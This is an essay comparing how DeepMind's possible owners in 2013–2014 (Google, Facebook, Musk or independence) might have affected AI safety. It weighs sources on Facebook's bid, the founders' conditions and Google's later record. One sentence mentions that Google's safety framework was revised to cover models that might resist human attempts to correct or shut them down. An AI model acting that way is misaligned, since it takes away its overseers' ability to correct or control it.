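# Facebook's bid for DeepMind and the other owners it might have had in 2013–2014

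## DeepMind and its choices in 2013

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory in London. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can. Google bought it in January 2014, for a price now usually given as $650 million, and still owns it. Facebook had also negotiated with the founders, and Elon Musk had tried to raise money for his own bid. The founders could also have rejected every offer and continued with investors' money. DeepMind became one of the few leading AI laboratories, so a different owner might have made the development of AI safer or less safe.

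### The company and its backers

Hassabis was 34 in 2010 and had already been a chess prodigy, a video game designer and a neuroscientist. Legg was a New Zealander with a doctorate in the theory of machine intelligence. Suleyman had no technical training; his background was in charity work, human rights policy and conflict resolution. The journalist Hodson writes in *DeepMind and Google* (2019) that the company was officially founded on 15 November 2010 and that its mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Few people in business took AI seriously at the time, let alone AGI.

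The founders worried about the dangers of AI from the beginning. Legg said in a 2011 interview that AI was his "number one risk for this century", according to the blog tianpan.co (2026). All three founders had some connection to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher known for warning about AI, who introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023). The founders justified building AI despite the risks by arguing that people who understood those risks were the right people to build it. Hassabis also told employees that DeepMind would stay independent, because he believed independence was the best protection against the technology becoming dangerous. By the founders' own earlier reasoning, selling DeepMind to anyone would reduce safety.

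Buyers became interested in DeepMind because of a program that learned to play old Atari video games by trial and error. It received only the pixels on the screen and the score, with no rules or examples of human play. A neural network estimated how many points each possible move would bring in the long run, and the program corrected those estimates as it saw the results of its moves. Earlier attempts to combine neural networks with this kind of learning had tended to fail, partly because successive frames of a game look almost the same, and a network that trains on them in order keeps overwriting what it has just learned. DeepMind addressed this with experience replay, in which the program stored its past moves and their results, then trained on random samples that mixed moments from different times.

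DeepMind's researchers ran the same program, unaltered, on seven games and published the results in December 2013. It beat all previous methods on six and the best human scores on three, tianpan.co reports. In Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, it learned to dig a tunnel at the side and send the ball in behind the wall. The work showed one method learning several different tasks, as the founders had been promising, though none of it was close to AGI.

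Thiel was the first major investor. According to Hodson, he provided £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind first raised, and his venture firm, Founders Fund, remained a backer. Musk invested next. Over lunch at SpaceX, his rocket company, Musk told Hassabis that a colony on Mars would be a refuge from disasters on Earth, and Hassabis pointed out that intelligent machines might follow the colonists there. Metz and colleagues write that Musk, who had not thought of this, soon invested to be closer to the technology. He may have invested $5 million, the figure given in 虎嗅网's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese article based partly on Hassabis's biography.

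The largest investment in DeepMind in 2013 came from Horizons Ventures, which invests the fortune of the Hong Kong businessman Li Ka-shing. Horizons supplied $13.6 million of a round of about $25 million, and Founders Fund, which had declined to lead the round, put in $9.2 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, wrote in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that his fund joined only in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. He was correcting the common claim that he was one of the original funders. A few of the backers cared strongly about AI safety, but a stake the size of Tallinn's would not have stopped a sale.

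### The sale to Google

Accounts differ on when the efforts to buy DeepMind began. According to Metz and colleagues, Google and Facebook were both trying to buy it by the end of 2012. Google had just paid $44 million in an auction to hire Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and two of his students. DeepMind had also bid but dropped out early. In their account, Hassabis concluded from the auction that a small company could not compete with the giants for researchers, and that it was time to sell.

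Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, approached Hassabis personally at Musk's birthday party in June 2013. On a walk, he argued that building the computing infrastructure for AGI would take up most of a career, and that Google had already built it. "Why don't you take advantage of what I've already created?" Page asked, in tianpan.co's retelling. Hassabis has repeated a version of this argument ever since. In an interview for Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), he said that the founders knew they were "sort of underselling", but that Google's computing power would bring AGI sooner. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) describes Google as a parent company that "prints cash".

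Talks ran through the autumn. Suleyman, who did much of the bargaining, asked about research budgets before discussing a price, including how much computing, how many hires and how much independence DeepMind would have. In December Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, inspected DeepMind's code, which was the main thing to inspect because the company had no product on sale and no revenue. News of the deal broke on 26 January 2014. Filings listed in Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)* show that by 3 February the company had reported that all three founders were no longer directors. They continued to run the laboratory as managers inside a Google subsidiary.

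Most of the detail about these talks comes from the people who sold DeepMind. Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), the fullest account, draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, but also on Suleyman, who is now estranged from him, and on rivals. Hassabis refused to be interviewed by Hodson, who relied on 25 mostly anonymous sources. Where the two accounts disagree, neither is clearly more reliable.

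Don Harrison, Google's lead negotiator, treated the deal as an acquihire, the purchase of a company mainly for its staff, so he started from a price per head. DeepMind had 30 to 40 core scientists, and at about $10 million each that came to $300–400 million. The founders replied that the company was worth roughly double that ($600–800 million). Harrison's own method also supported a higher price, since Google had paid nearly $15 million a head in the Hinton auction. Google eventually paid $650 million, or between $16 million and $22 million per core scientist.

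That final figure is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. Two days after the news broke, Daily Research News' *Google Buys AI Start-Up DeepMind* (2014) gave a range of $400–500 million. Hodson gives $600 million, and Fortune's interviewer still gave about $500 million in 2026. The differences matter mostly because people often say that Facebook offered more, and it is not always clear which figure they are comparing its offer with.

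### The two conditions

According to Metz and colleagues, the founders wanted more than money from any buyer. They asked that the buyer not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee DeepMind's AGI technology. According to tianpan.co, they also asked that DeepMind stay in London and set its own research agenda.

The contract is not public, and the strength of the safeguard depends on its exact wording. Hodson's source described an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drafted by senior London barristers, that gave an ethics board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might be created. Another source said that all three founders sat on that board. The board was therefore not independent of DeepMind, and "independent" seems to have meant independent of Google's management. If the agreement covered only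 AGI, it left everything short of AGI under ordinary corporate control, and the parties could have disagreed about what counted as AGI. tianpan.co describes a much wider safeguard, a board with authority over the use of DeepMind's technology across the whole of Google.

Harrison found the conditions hard to accept, and they would trouble any corporate buyer. Google was about to spend several hundred million dollars on a company whose whole value lay in what it might one day invent. Under the board clause, Google could not decide alone what to do with such an invention. The military clause permanently ruled out military customers, and it would become harder to honour as DeepMind's methods spread into the rest of Google's software. Google agreed to both conditions, but neither promise survived in its original form, and in 2025 Perrigo's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the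 Military* described the military pledge as "no more".

### What would count as safer

The founders had four options in 2013, at least on paper:

- sell to Google
- sell to Facebook, which was in talks with them in the same months
- sell to Musk, who was looking for financing together with Luke Nosek, a partner at Founders Fund
- stay independent and raise more from private investors

The claim that one of the last three would have been safer is counterfactual, so it needs a baseline to compare that owner with. The baseline here is DeepMind under Google from 2014 to 2026, a period that ends with Hassabis stepping back to become the laboratory's chair and Koray Kavukcuoglu, its technology chief, taking over the daily running (Constantin, 2026, *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*). Because the baseline is what Google did, not what it promised, an alternative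 owner could have behaved rather badly and still have been safer.

"Safer" also needs to be broken down, because an owner can be careful about one thing and reckless about another. Five criteria cover most of what people argue about, and an owner's safety trajectory is how its conduct on them changes over the years.

- Control over use: a good result is a body that can refuse the owner and make the refusal stick, and a bad one is a single executive or founder who answers to nobody.
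- Safety research: it goes well if the owner pays for serious work on keeping powerful systems under human control, and keeps paying when money is short; it goes badly if that work withers or turns into public relations.
- Release policy: a careful owner tests its systems and holds back what it cannot make safe, while a careless one releases first and finds out later, or publishes open weights (a trained model's parameters, which anyone can then run and alter) for a system too dangerous to be loose.
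- Military and surveillance use: the good case is a limit that still binds when a large contract is on offer, and the bad case is sale to armies and police forces with no outside check.
- Effect on the pace of the race: ownership helps if it leaves rival laboratories with less reason to hurry, and harms if it frightens them into going faster or brings new ones into being.

Not everyone would score these the same way. Open weights let criminals misuse a model, but they also let outside researchers study it, and Hassabis now argues that working with democratic governments on defence is the responsible course. The last yardstick is the hardest to apply because it depends on how other people react. Metz and colleagues trace the founding of OpenAI in 2015 partly to Musk's anger at losing DeepMind to Page. If they are right, the sale to Google helped create Google's most important competitor, a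 downside that an assessment of Google's own conduct would miss.

Arguments about the sale often confuse which owner would have been safer with which options the founders could have carried through in 2013–2014. Showing that Musk could never have closed a deal doesn't show how he would have treated the laboratory. Nor can Hassabis be criticized for failing to keep DeepMind independent if nobody would have paid for it, however good that outcome might have been. Feasibility depends on what the parties wanted and could afford at the time. The later record, including a great deal that nobody could have known in 2013, is relevant to judging which owner would have been safer.

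The founders' preference is less decisive than it seems. Hassabis says he chose Google because it would get him to AGI faster. That reason concerns the speed of progress, and it may even count against the choice on the fifth yardstick.

Accounts also differ on whether Hassabis had to sell. Hodson says he did not, because DeepMind had plenty of cash and he had sketched a plan to fund research by designing games. Metz and colleagues say he had decided he had no choice. Both could be right if DeepMind had enough money to employ fifty researchers for a while but far too little for the computers Page was offering.

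## Checking what Facebook offered

Facebook offered DeepMind's founders more money than Google did, but the usual claim that it outbid Google may be wrong for the other shareholders. Facebook is also usually said to have lost because Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, would not accept the founders' safety conditions. That is less certain, because in the fullest account of the talks, Hassabis said no for a different reason.

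No offer letter or contract from the talks is public, so the evidence is what participants told reporters, mostly many years later. It seems fair to call a claim well supported if at least two authors made it from their own reporting, single-sourced if only one did, and disputed if the accounts contradict each other. Even a well-supported claim could come from the same two or three people, because few took part in the talks.

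### Who reported the talks

Facebook's talks with DeepMind became public almost as soon as the sale to Google did. The technology news site Re/code broke the story of the sale in January 2014. The Information, another technology site, then reported that Facebook had been "in serious acquisition talks with DeepMind late last year", as quoted in ETCentric's *Deep Learning*. Kennedy (2014), in *Google acquires AI start-up DeepMind Technologies for US$500m*, also wrote that Google had beaten Facebook to the deal, but such repetitions add little to the original reports.

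Those first reports deserve weight because they were written before DeepMind was famous, when nobody had much reason to make the story of its sale neater. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google Acquires London-based AI Company DeepMind for $500m* mentioned both the Facebook talks and Google's promise of an ethics board, but said it was unclear why the talks had failed. The explanation that connects the failure to the ethics board seems to have come later.

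Facebook's side said little about the bid for a decade. In November 2016, Business Insider interviewed Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI research, for *Facebook's AI guru thinks DeepMind is too far away from the 'mothership'* (2016). When the reporter raised the rumour that Facebook had once wanted DeepMind, LeCun would neither confirm nor deny it, according to ArnoldIT's *Facebook AI pro Throws Shade at DeepMind Headquarters* (2016). He could easily have denied the rumour if it had been false, so his response is weak evidence that it was true.

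The safety explanation appears in a December 2023 New York Times article by Metz and colleagues, who interviewed more than 80 people about the early AI industry. They cite three unnamed people for the date of the talks, but no source for their claim that Zuckerberg offered the founders a bigger payout than Google and would not agree to the conditions. Metz had written about the same events in his 2021 book, *Genius Makers*. A podcast host quoted on Podcast Mentions, an index of books that podcasts discuss, recalls reading in it that the founders would have made about twice as much from Facebook. Because Metz wrote the book and co-wrote the article, they count as one source.

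The journalist Parmy Olson (2025) cites a person familiar with Facebook's offer who put it at $800 million, not counting the bonuses that buyers usually pay founders who stay on for four or five years. The figure appears in *Dominavimas*, the Lithuanian edition of Olson's 2024 book *Supremacy*.

Zuckerberg finally spoke about the bid in 2024. *‘Respect’: Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg on how Google DeepMind CEO negotiated* (Sharma, 2024) places the remark at an event held by South Park Commons, a community for people starting companies. In the clip Fortune published as *Mark Zuckerberg wanted to buy DeepMind* (2024), Zuckerberg confirms that he wanted the company and says Hassabis did "a very good job of playing me off of Google" over the price. This is the only on-the-record account from the top of Facebook, and Zuckerberg had little reason to invent a story in which somebody outmanoeuvred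 him. But the clip does not mention the conditions, and the account is convenient for him because losing to a clever negotiator sounds better than losing for refusing to promise to be careful.

Mallaby's book followed in March 2026, with an extract in the Wall Street Journal. Hassabis is its main source, and its account of the Facebook episode makes him look shrewd.

### The dinner and the new laboratory

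In Mallaby's account, Suleyman handled the talks with Amin Zoufonoun, Zuckerberg's deputy for acquisitions, while Hassabis had dinner with Zuckerberg to judge him in person. Zuckerberg was enthusiastic about AI. To find out whether he believed in AI in particular or liked new technology in general, Hassabis also brought up virtual reality and 3-D printing, and Zuckerberg was enthusiastic about those too. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's book, Hassabis turned him down because Zuckerberg could not see that AI was more important than the other two.

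The story comes from a single source, but Facebook's later deal for Oculus, a maker of virtual-reality headsets, makes it believable. Facebook agreed to pay about $2 billion for the company in March 2014, two months after Google bought DeepMind. Page would have passed the same test easily. Olson reports that Page told Hassabis he had thought of Google as an AI company since 1998, when it was still in a friend's garage.

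The dinner was a sensible way for Hassabis to test whether Zuckerberg was committed enough to pay for AGI. An owner who sees AI as one promising product among several may cut the laboratory's budget when another product looks better, or put its researchers to work on advertising. But the dinner was a poor test of whether Zuckerberg would build and use AGI safely, since an owner who thinks AI is the most important technology in history may also be in the greatest hurry to build it.

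After failing to get DeepMind, Zuckerberg built his own laboratory and hired LeCun, then a professor at New York University (NYU), to run it. Lever (2013), in *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab*, reported the appointment on 9 December 2013. Braun (2013), in *Mark Zuckerberg NIPS*, relays social media reports that Facebook announced it at a party during that year's main conference on neural networks, at Lake Tahoe, and that Zuckerberg also sat on a panel there. One researcher complained that Zuckerberg had turned up with uniformed guards, according to MIT Technology Review's *Business Impact*.

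LeCun gave a less dramatic account of his hiring in an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science. He said that Facebook wanted advice on how to get into deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) and called him and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field. Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, then asked LeCun whether he would like to join. This is consistent with Mallaby's account, since a company that wanted to catch up quickly could easily have courted DeepMind and LeCun at the same time and settled for the one it could get. Zuckerberg says in the Fortune clip that DeepMind went to Google and "we kind of did it ourselves". The claim that Facebook's laboratory was partly a substitute for DeepMind is therefore well supported.

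After taking the job, LeCun tried to poach Koray Kavukcuoglu, a DeepMind researcher who had been his doctoral student and who now runs the laboratory from day to day. Only Mallaby reports the attempt, which failed. There is much better evidence of wider pressure on DeepMind's staff to leave. Legg told Olson that famous people were phoning his researchers unexpectedly and offering to triple their salaries, which were about $100,000 a year. A former employee said that Zuckerberg was one of the callers, and that DeepMind had to sell or competitors would have torn it to pieces.

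DeepMind's value lay in its staff, so a buyer the founders turned down could still try to get much of what it wanted by hiring the researchers one by one. Refusing Facebook therefore gave the founders a reason to close a deal with Google quickly.

### What the bonuses did to the price

The claim that Facebook offered more money than Google is ambiguous because of how Facebook proposed to pay. According to Mallaby, it offered a low price for DeepMind's shares and large signing bonuses for the founders. A higher share price benefits all shareholders in proportion to their holdings, while a signing bonus goes only to the person who signs.

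To see how much this matters, suppose one founder owns 21% of the company and outside investors own 60%. *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* (Knowles, 2026), a review of Mallaby's book, reports that Hassabis netted $136 million of Google's $650 million, which is where the 21% comes from. The 60%, the $400 million price for the shares and the $100 million bonus are made up. The last column uses Olson's figure for the real offer.

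| | Google at $650 million | Facebook, invented: $400 million plus a bonus | Facebook, Olson's figure: $800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder's 21% of the shares | $136 million | $84 million | $168 million |
| Founder's bonus | none assumed | $100 million | not known |
| Founder's total | $136 million | $184 million | $168 million plus any bonus |
| Investors' 60% of the shares | $390 million | $240 million | $480 million |

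In the invented case, the founder gains $48 million by choosing Facebook and the investors lose $150 million. However much the investors lose, Facebook is the better deal for him if the bonus is larger than his 21% stake multiplied by the $250 million gap between the two share prices, or about $53 million.

The remaining 19% of the shares belonged to the other founders and the staff, who would lose about $48 million at the lower share price. Facebook could make up that loss with more bonuses and still spend only about $548 million in total, roughly $100 million less than Google. Everyone who worked at DeepMind would be at least as well off, at the investors' expense.

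It is hard to see why the investors would have agreed. The buyer of a private company needs its shareholders to sell, and investors with 60% of the shares could normally block a deal. In the example, blocking it would be worth $150 million to them, provided they knew what Google was willing to pay. The founders were also directors with legal duties to the company, and a director who accepts a lower share price along with a large bonus for himself has an obvious conflict of interest.

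If Mallaby is right about the structure, investors might have voted down Facebook's original offer. Facebook could have solved this by paying more for the shares, and it had the money. Olson notes that it had bought the photo-sharing service Instagram for $1 billion about a year earlier and was about to pay $19 billion for WhatsApp, a messaging service. Investors would probably have accepted a sale to Facebook at some price.

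At Olson's figure of $800 million, by contrast, the investors would have made $90 million more from Facebook than from Google. Olson says outright that Google paid far less than Zuckerberg had offered. The source may have mistakenly included the bonuses in the total, or remembered the founders' own valuation of the company, which went up to $800 million. This is guesswork, and the other account could equally be wrong.

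*Genius Makers* says the founders would have made about twice as much from Facebook. To double his $136 million, the founder in the example would need a bonus of about $190 million if Facebook paid $400 million for the shares, and about $105 million even if it paid $800 million. If the doubling is right, bonuses made up a large part of Facebook's offer at either price. This also fits the account by Metz and colleagues, who describe a bigger payout to the founders but do not mention a higher price for the company.

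There is good evidence that the founders personally would have earned more from Facebook, but it is disputed whether Facebook also put a higher value on DeepMind as a whole. If Mallaby is right, the founders gave up money by choosing Google, while Thiel, Li Ka-shing and the other backers gained. If Olson is right, everybody gave up money. Either way, the founders had some reason other than their own payout for preferring Google.

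### When the talks began and who ended them

Metz and colleagues give a date of late 2012, but The Information's January 2014 report puts the serious talks in late 2013, and Mallaby also places them that autumn. Olson gives no date, but puts the offer about a year after the Instagram purchase, which would also put it in 2013.

The disagreement may be mostly about wording. Metz and colleagues say that the companies were "angling" for the laboratory, which could describe a few exploratory conversations. Separate evidence suggests that Google started early. In January 2014, Daily Research News cited a Forbes report that Google had tried and failed to buy DeepMind in 2012. No similar report from the time has turned up for Facebook. Serious negotiations in late 2013 are well supported, but only one source supports Facebook's interest in 2012.

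The accounts also differ on who ended the talks. Business Insider, later summarizing The Information's early report, wrote only that the conversations fell through. In Olson's version, Hassabis told Zuckerberg that DeepMind was for sale only with an ethics and safety board, Zuckerberg refused, and the negotiations collapsed, which makes it sound as if Facebook walked away. But Olson also describes Hassabis as having rejected a generous offer, and writes that Page knew about the rejection when Google began to negotiate. In Mallaby's version, Hassabis decided against Zuckerberg after the dinner. Zuckerberg says that he wanted DeepMind and that it went to Google.

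None of the accounts describes Facebook losing interest or withdrawing its offer. There is good evidence that DeepMind turned Facebook down, even if it did so because Facebook would not agree to a term it wanted.

### Whether the safety conditions decided it

Metz and colleagues say that Zuckerberg would not agree to the sale conditions. Olson says that he would not agree to the board because he wanted to expand an advertising business, not look after a separate AI company with its own mission and ethics rules. Mallaby instead says that the deputy dismissed governance when Suleyman raised it, and that Hassabis turned Zuckerberg down because he thought Zuckerberg lacked conviction about AI.

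These versions can be partly reconciled, because Suleyman and Hassabis were dealing with different people and cared about different things. According to *Book review*, Suleyman was the keenest of DeepMind's leaders on an ethics and safety board, and Olson writes that Hassabis and Legg opposed the idea until he persuaded them. Both men could be remembering truthfully, Suleyman that Facebook failed on governance and Hassabis that Zuckerberg failed the test at dinner. If so, safety was Suleyman's reason for refusing but not the main reason for Hassabis, whose decision counted most.

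But Olson has Hassabis himself taking the demand for a board back to Zuckerberg and hearing a clear no. That is hard to square with a deputy waving the subject away, unless both things happened at different points in the talks. The grades therefore have to differ:

- That Facebook never agreed to an ethics and safety board is well supported, since all three accounts have it.
- That Zuckerberg personally refused one is disputed. Two of the accounts say so, and the most detailed one gives the part to somebody else.
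- That safety was the reason for the founders' refusal is disputed too.

In judging Facebook as an owner, it matters whether Zuckerberg or his deputy dismissed the demand. If Zuckerberg had heard it in full and rejected it, that would be some evidence of how he would have governed the laboratory. A dismissal by his deputy is much weaker evidence, because negotiators routinely resist awkward clauses until the other side insists. Google's negotiator also disliked the conditions, and Google gave way only after months of argument. If Mallaby is right, nobody pressed Facebook hard enough to find out whether it would have given way too.

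It is also unclear what Facebook objected to. Metz and colleagues refer to both conditions, but the board is the only demand in Olson's Facebook scenes. A ban on military use would have barely restricted a social network in 2013, while a board with legal control over DeepMind's most powerful technology would have denied Facebook what it was paying for. So the refusal is poor evidence that Zuckerberg wanted to sell AI to armies, and somewhat better evidence that he wanted undivided control.

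Olson, the only source for this detail, writes that Suleyman proposed the board in response to Facebook's offer, because the founders suddenly faced a buyer who wanted fast growth, whereas their earlier backers had wanted caution. If this is right, the demand that Google later accepted began as a defence against Zuckerberg, and DeepMind might have sold itself with weaker protection if Facebook had never made an offer.

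### A real option or a lever on Google

Zuckerberg's remark could be read as a sign that Facebook's bid was only a bargaining chip. The founders certainly gained from having a second bidder. Google paid far more than its opening valuation, though the Hinton auction would have pushed the price up anyway. It is not known how much of the increase was due to Facebook.

How the founders could have used Facebook's bid to bargain with Google depends on the order of events. In Olson's version, Facebook came first, then Musk, then Google, which made contact only at the end of 2013. By then the founders would already have refused Facebook's offer and had no live bid to use against Google. But Page had approached Hassabis by June 2013, so Olson's sequence is probably too simple. Mallaby describes overlapping talks, which fits better with Zuckerberg's memory of being played off against Google. Even if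 the talks did overlap, the founders' bargaining position must have weakened by 9 December, when Facebook announced that LeCun would run its own laboratory. Google was still inspecting DeepMind's code that month, and it went on to pay the full price.

The claim that the founders used Facebook to raise Google's price is fairly well supported, since the man who lost the bidding says so and the talks overlapped. But no source claims that they never meant to sell to Facebook. Suleyman negotiated terms, and Hassabis took the trouble to find out what Zuckerberg believed, which would have been unnecessary if they were only using Facebook to get a better offer. Bluffing would also have been risky when so many companies were trying to hire DeepMind's staff.

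Facebook had the money and wanted DeepMind, so a sale to it was feasible, unlike many of the sales to other owners that people have speculated about. Facebook was probably the founders' second choice. If Google had dropped out in the autumn of 2013, they would have been left with a buyer whose chief executive had not convinced Hassabis, a price per share that their investors might have resisted, and no agreed ethics board. They could have asked for the board again, but they would have had much less bargaining power without a rival bidder.

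## Setting the baseline of Google ownership

By 2026 neither of the founders' two conditions restrained Google. The ethics board had met once, and the Pentagon had the right to use Gemini, DeepMind's family of AI models, for classified work. Another owner would therefore not have had to do much to match Google on control and military use. Google did better on safety research and release policy, where another owner could easily have done worse.

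### The Review Agreement and an early test

The founders' main legal protection was the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which both companies signed in the year before the sale. According to Hodson, it prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that Google had made a real concession and that DeepMind had solid legal grounds for keeping control of its most dangerous technology.

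That assessment comes from one anonymous source, and DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement. Even if the source was right, the agreement covered only AGI, which was a serious weakness. If AGI arrives through many improvements to commercial products, Google will have built much of its business on the technology before the board has any power over it, and will then be very reluctant to give it up.

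Hodson also described two informal protections. First, many employees felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, which had reason to keep him happy because it would rather employ them indirectly than lose them to Facebook or Apple. Second, DeepMind brought Google good publicity. Neither protection depended on legal enforcement, but the first would last only as long as staff were willing to follow Hassabis if he left, and the second only as long as DeepMind kept producing impressive results.

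An early test came in health care, where Suleyman set up a division in 2016 to develop Streams, an app that would warn doctors when a patient's condition was getting worse. He promised that DeepMind would never link patient data with Google's accounts, products or services, and he appointed an Independent Review Panel to oversee the work. In November 2018 Google took over the division, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. DeepMind said that contracts would move only with the hospitals' consent and that the change did not allow Google to use the data in other products. Still, Google had absorbed a division that Suleyman had publicly promised to keep separate.

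The panel had problems before Google stepped in. One member, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017 because he thought it was more for show than for oversight. Several people told Hodson that Bracken had asked for the powers of a non-executive director and that Suleyman scoffed. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this, and the panel's head defended the panel, saying its members could speak freely in public. If the story is true, Suleyman did not want a strong board overseeing him, even though he was the founder who had pushed hardest for one over Google, and it is harder to blame the failure of oversight on Google alone.

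### One meeting at SpaceX

Musk hosted the ethics board's first meeting at SpaceX in August 2015. Metz and colleagues report that Suleyman warned that AI would destroy jobs and that public anger would follow. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, thought these fears were overblown. Page agreed because he expected AI to create more jobs than it took away.

The board might have survived its argument about jobs, but it also had a conflict of interest. Musk was about to help found OpenAI, which announced its plans that December. Google could hardly keep discussing DeepMind's most sensitive work with someone backing a competitor. DeepMind's founders had wanted outsiders on the board because they would be independent of Google, but the outsiders who knew and cared most about AGI were also the most likely to start or fund a rival.

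The board never met again. TIME reported in 2024 that Google soon replaced the board with its AI Principles, a company-wide policy from 2018. Under the principles, Google could develop technology that might cause harm if it concluded that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and military customers were not ruled out. Google had written the principles itself and could change them at any time.

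### Project Mario

The founders tried from 2015 to 2019 to negotiate a better arrangement, an effort DeepMind called Project Mario. One proposal was a nine-person board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet (the parent company Google created in 2015) and three independent members.

If such a board had decided by simple majority, a motion would have needed five votes to pass. Alphabet and DeepMind would each have needed the support of two of the three independent members, so whoever chose those members would have had a great deal of power. Even if they were chosen fairly, Alphabet would have been paying all of DeepMind's bills while accepting that it could lose a vote on what to do with the results.

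Sundar Pichai, who became Google's chief executive in 2015, understandably objected, since a company cannot comfortably plan its future around technology that someone else may withhold. Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021) notes that he had called AI the key to Google's future.

The two sides then considered splitting the company, so that Google could keep part of DeepMind while the rest became more independent. Any such split would be difficult because the same research is useful to both halves. DeepMind was already selling services to other Alphabet companies, with sales of £54 million in 2017, and a better learning method could both improve a Google product and bring AGI closer.

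In 2018 the talks produced a term sheet, normally a non-binding summary of proposed terms, for $15 billion of funding from Alphabet. By Hodson's figures, DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017. At that rate the money would have lasted about forty years, but DeepMind's costs were rising quickly, so it would have run out much sooner. The amount still suggests that Alphabet considered the idea seriously and wasn't just trying to placate researchers. However, DeepMind would have depended on Alphabet for money, so it would still have had to worry about what Alphabet wanted.

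The founders also lined up outside money in case they had to leave. Axios, citing Mallaby, reports that lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let them leave. The talks collapsed in 2019. That December, Pichai, who had objected to the founders' plan, replaced Page as head of Alphabet and now had the final say. Hodson had described Page as DeepMind's sympathiser at the highest level, so the founders also lost their best ally.

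The public learned of the failure in May 2021 from the Wall Street Journal, which gave different dates. According to Fudzilla's summary of the article, Hassabis told staff on a video call in April 2021 that the effort to win a more autonomous structure was over. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, adds that the options had included a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. Most likely, serious bargaining stopped in 2019 and Hassabis did not tell everyone until 2021 that nothing would come of it. TIME mentions a failed bid for autonomy in 2021, which is probably the same effort dated by its announcement.

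The accounts agree that a board made up mainly of senior Google executives would now review DeepMind's work. Project Mario would have denied Google that majority. Suleyman, who had moved to Google in 2020, sat on the board, and Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, was about to join it.

### Google's score on the five yardsticks

The table scores each yardstick from 0 (the bad case) to 10 (the good case). The scores are rough judgements, and a difference of one point means little. The earlier column covers the period around 2018, when DeepMind was still largely separate and Google had just published its AI Principles.

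| Yardstick | About 2018 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Control over use | 4 | 2 |
| Safety research | 6 | 6 |
| Release policy | 7 | 5 |
| Military and surveillance use | 6 | 2 |
| Effect on the pace of the race | 4 | 2 |

**Control over use.** In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. DeepMind became much less separate from the rest of Google, but Hassabis took charge of the combined laboratory, which gave him more power inside Google than any ethics board would have. He may not have seen this as a victory, as The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Demis Hassabis reportedly 'deeply frustrated' by Google AI Deepmind merger* relays a report that he had considered leaving before the merger and disliked the new emphasis on commercial products.

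Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Kavukcuoglu, who took over from Hassabis in August 2026, has the title of senior vice president and reports to Pichai. Engineers interviewed for Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026) took this to mean that Google was absorbing the laboratory. A Google spokesperson disputed that and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research. But autonomy in research does not give DeepMind control over how its models are used, and nobody outside Google's management can now stop Google from using them as it wishes.

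**Safety research.** Throughout its years at Google, DeepMind has funded research on keeping advanced AI under human control. Its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, lists capabilities that would make a model dangerous and commits the company to testing for them and adding protections as a model approaches them. A September 2025 revision also covered models that might resist human attempts to correct or shut them down.

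This is Google's best score, in large part because the company is wealthy enough that it has never had to choose between funding safety research and paying its staff. The score would be higher if someone outside Google decided when a model had reached a dangerous level. According to *Google revises AI principles, lifting ban on weapons and surveillance applications*, Google says it also takes advice from independent experts, but it can ignore that advice.

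**Release policy.** DeepMind was cautious about publishing at first. In 2019 some of its researchers complained to Hodson that they needed layers of internal approval to submit a paper, and DeepMind said it was being careful not to scare the public. It dropped that caution after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, according to *Book review*, and Hassabis began to talk of "wartime".

Google still keeps its strongest models, the Gemini series, closed. It publishes the weights of a separate series, Gemma, and The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal and walked away* notes that it released Gemma 4 in April 2026 under a licence that lets anyone use it. That seems a reasonable compromise, although people had downloaded Gemma models more than 900 million times by August 2026, and Google cannot recall the copies. DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the company had neglected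 Gemini 3.5 Pro's coding abilities, so the model's long delay in 2026 should not count as caution.

**Military and surveillance use.** TIME reports that Google's promise in the sale covered surveillance as well as military use. For some years, Google's staff could enforce something close to that promise. In 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract expire.

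The promise then failed gradually. Google put DeepMind's technology into its cloud software, which it sold to governments and armed forces, including Israel's Ministry of Defense. In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind workers, about 5% of the staff, signed a letter asking their leaders to end military access and set up a body to prevent it. Three months later the leaders had done neither. In February 2025 Google deleted its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

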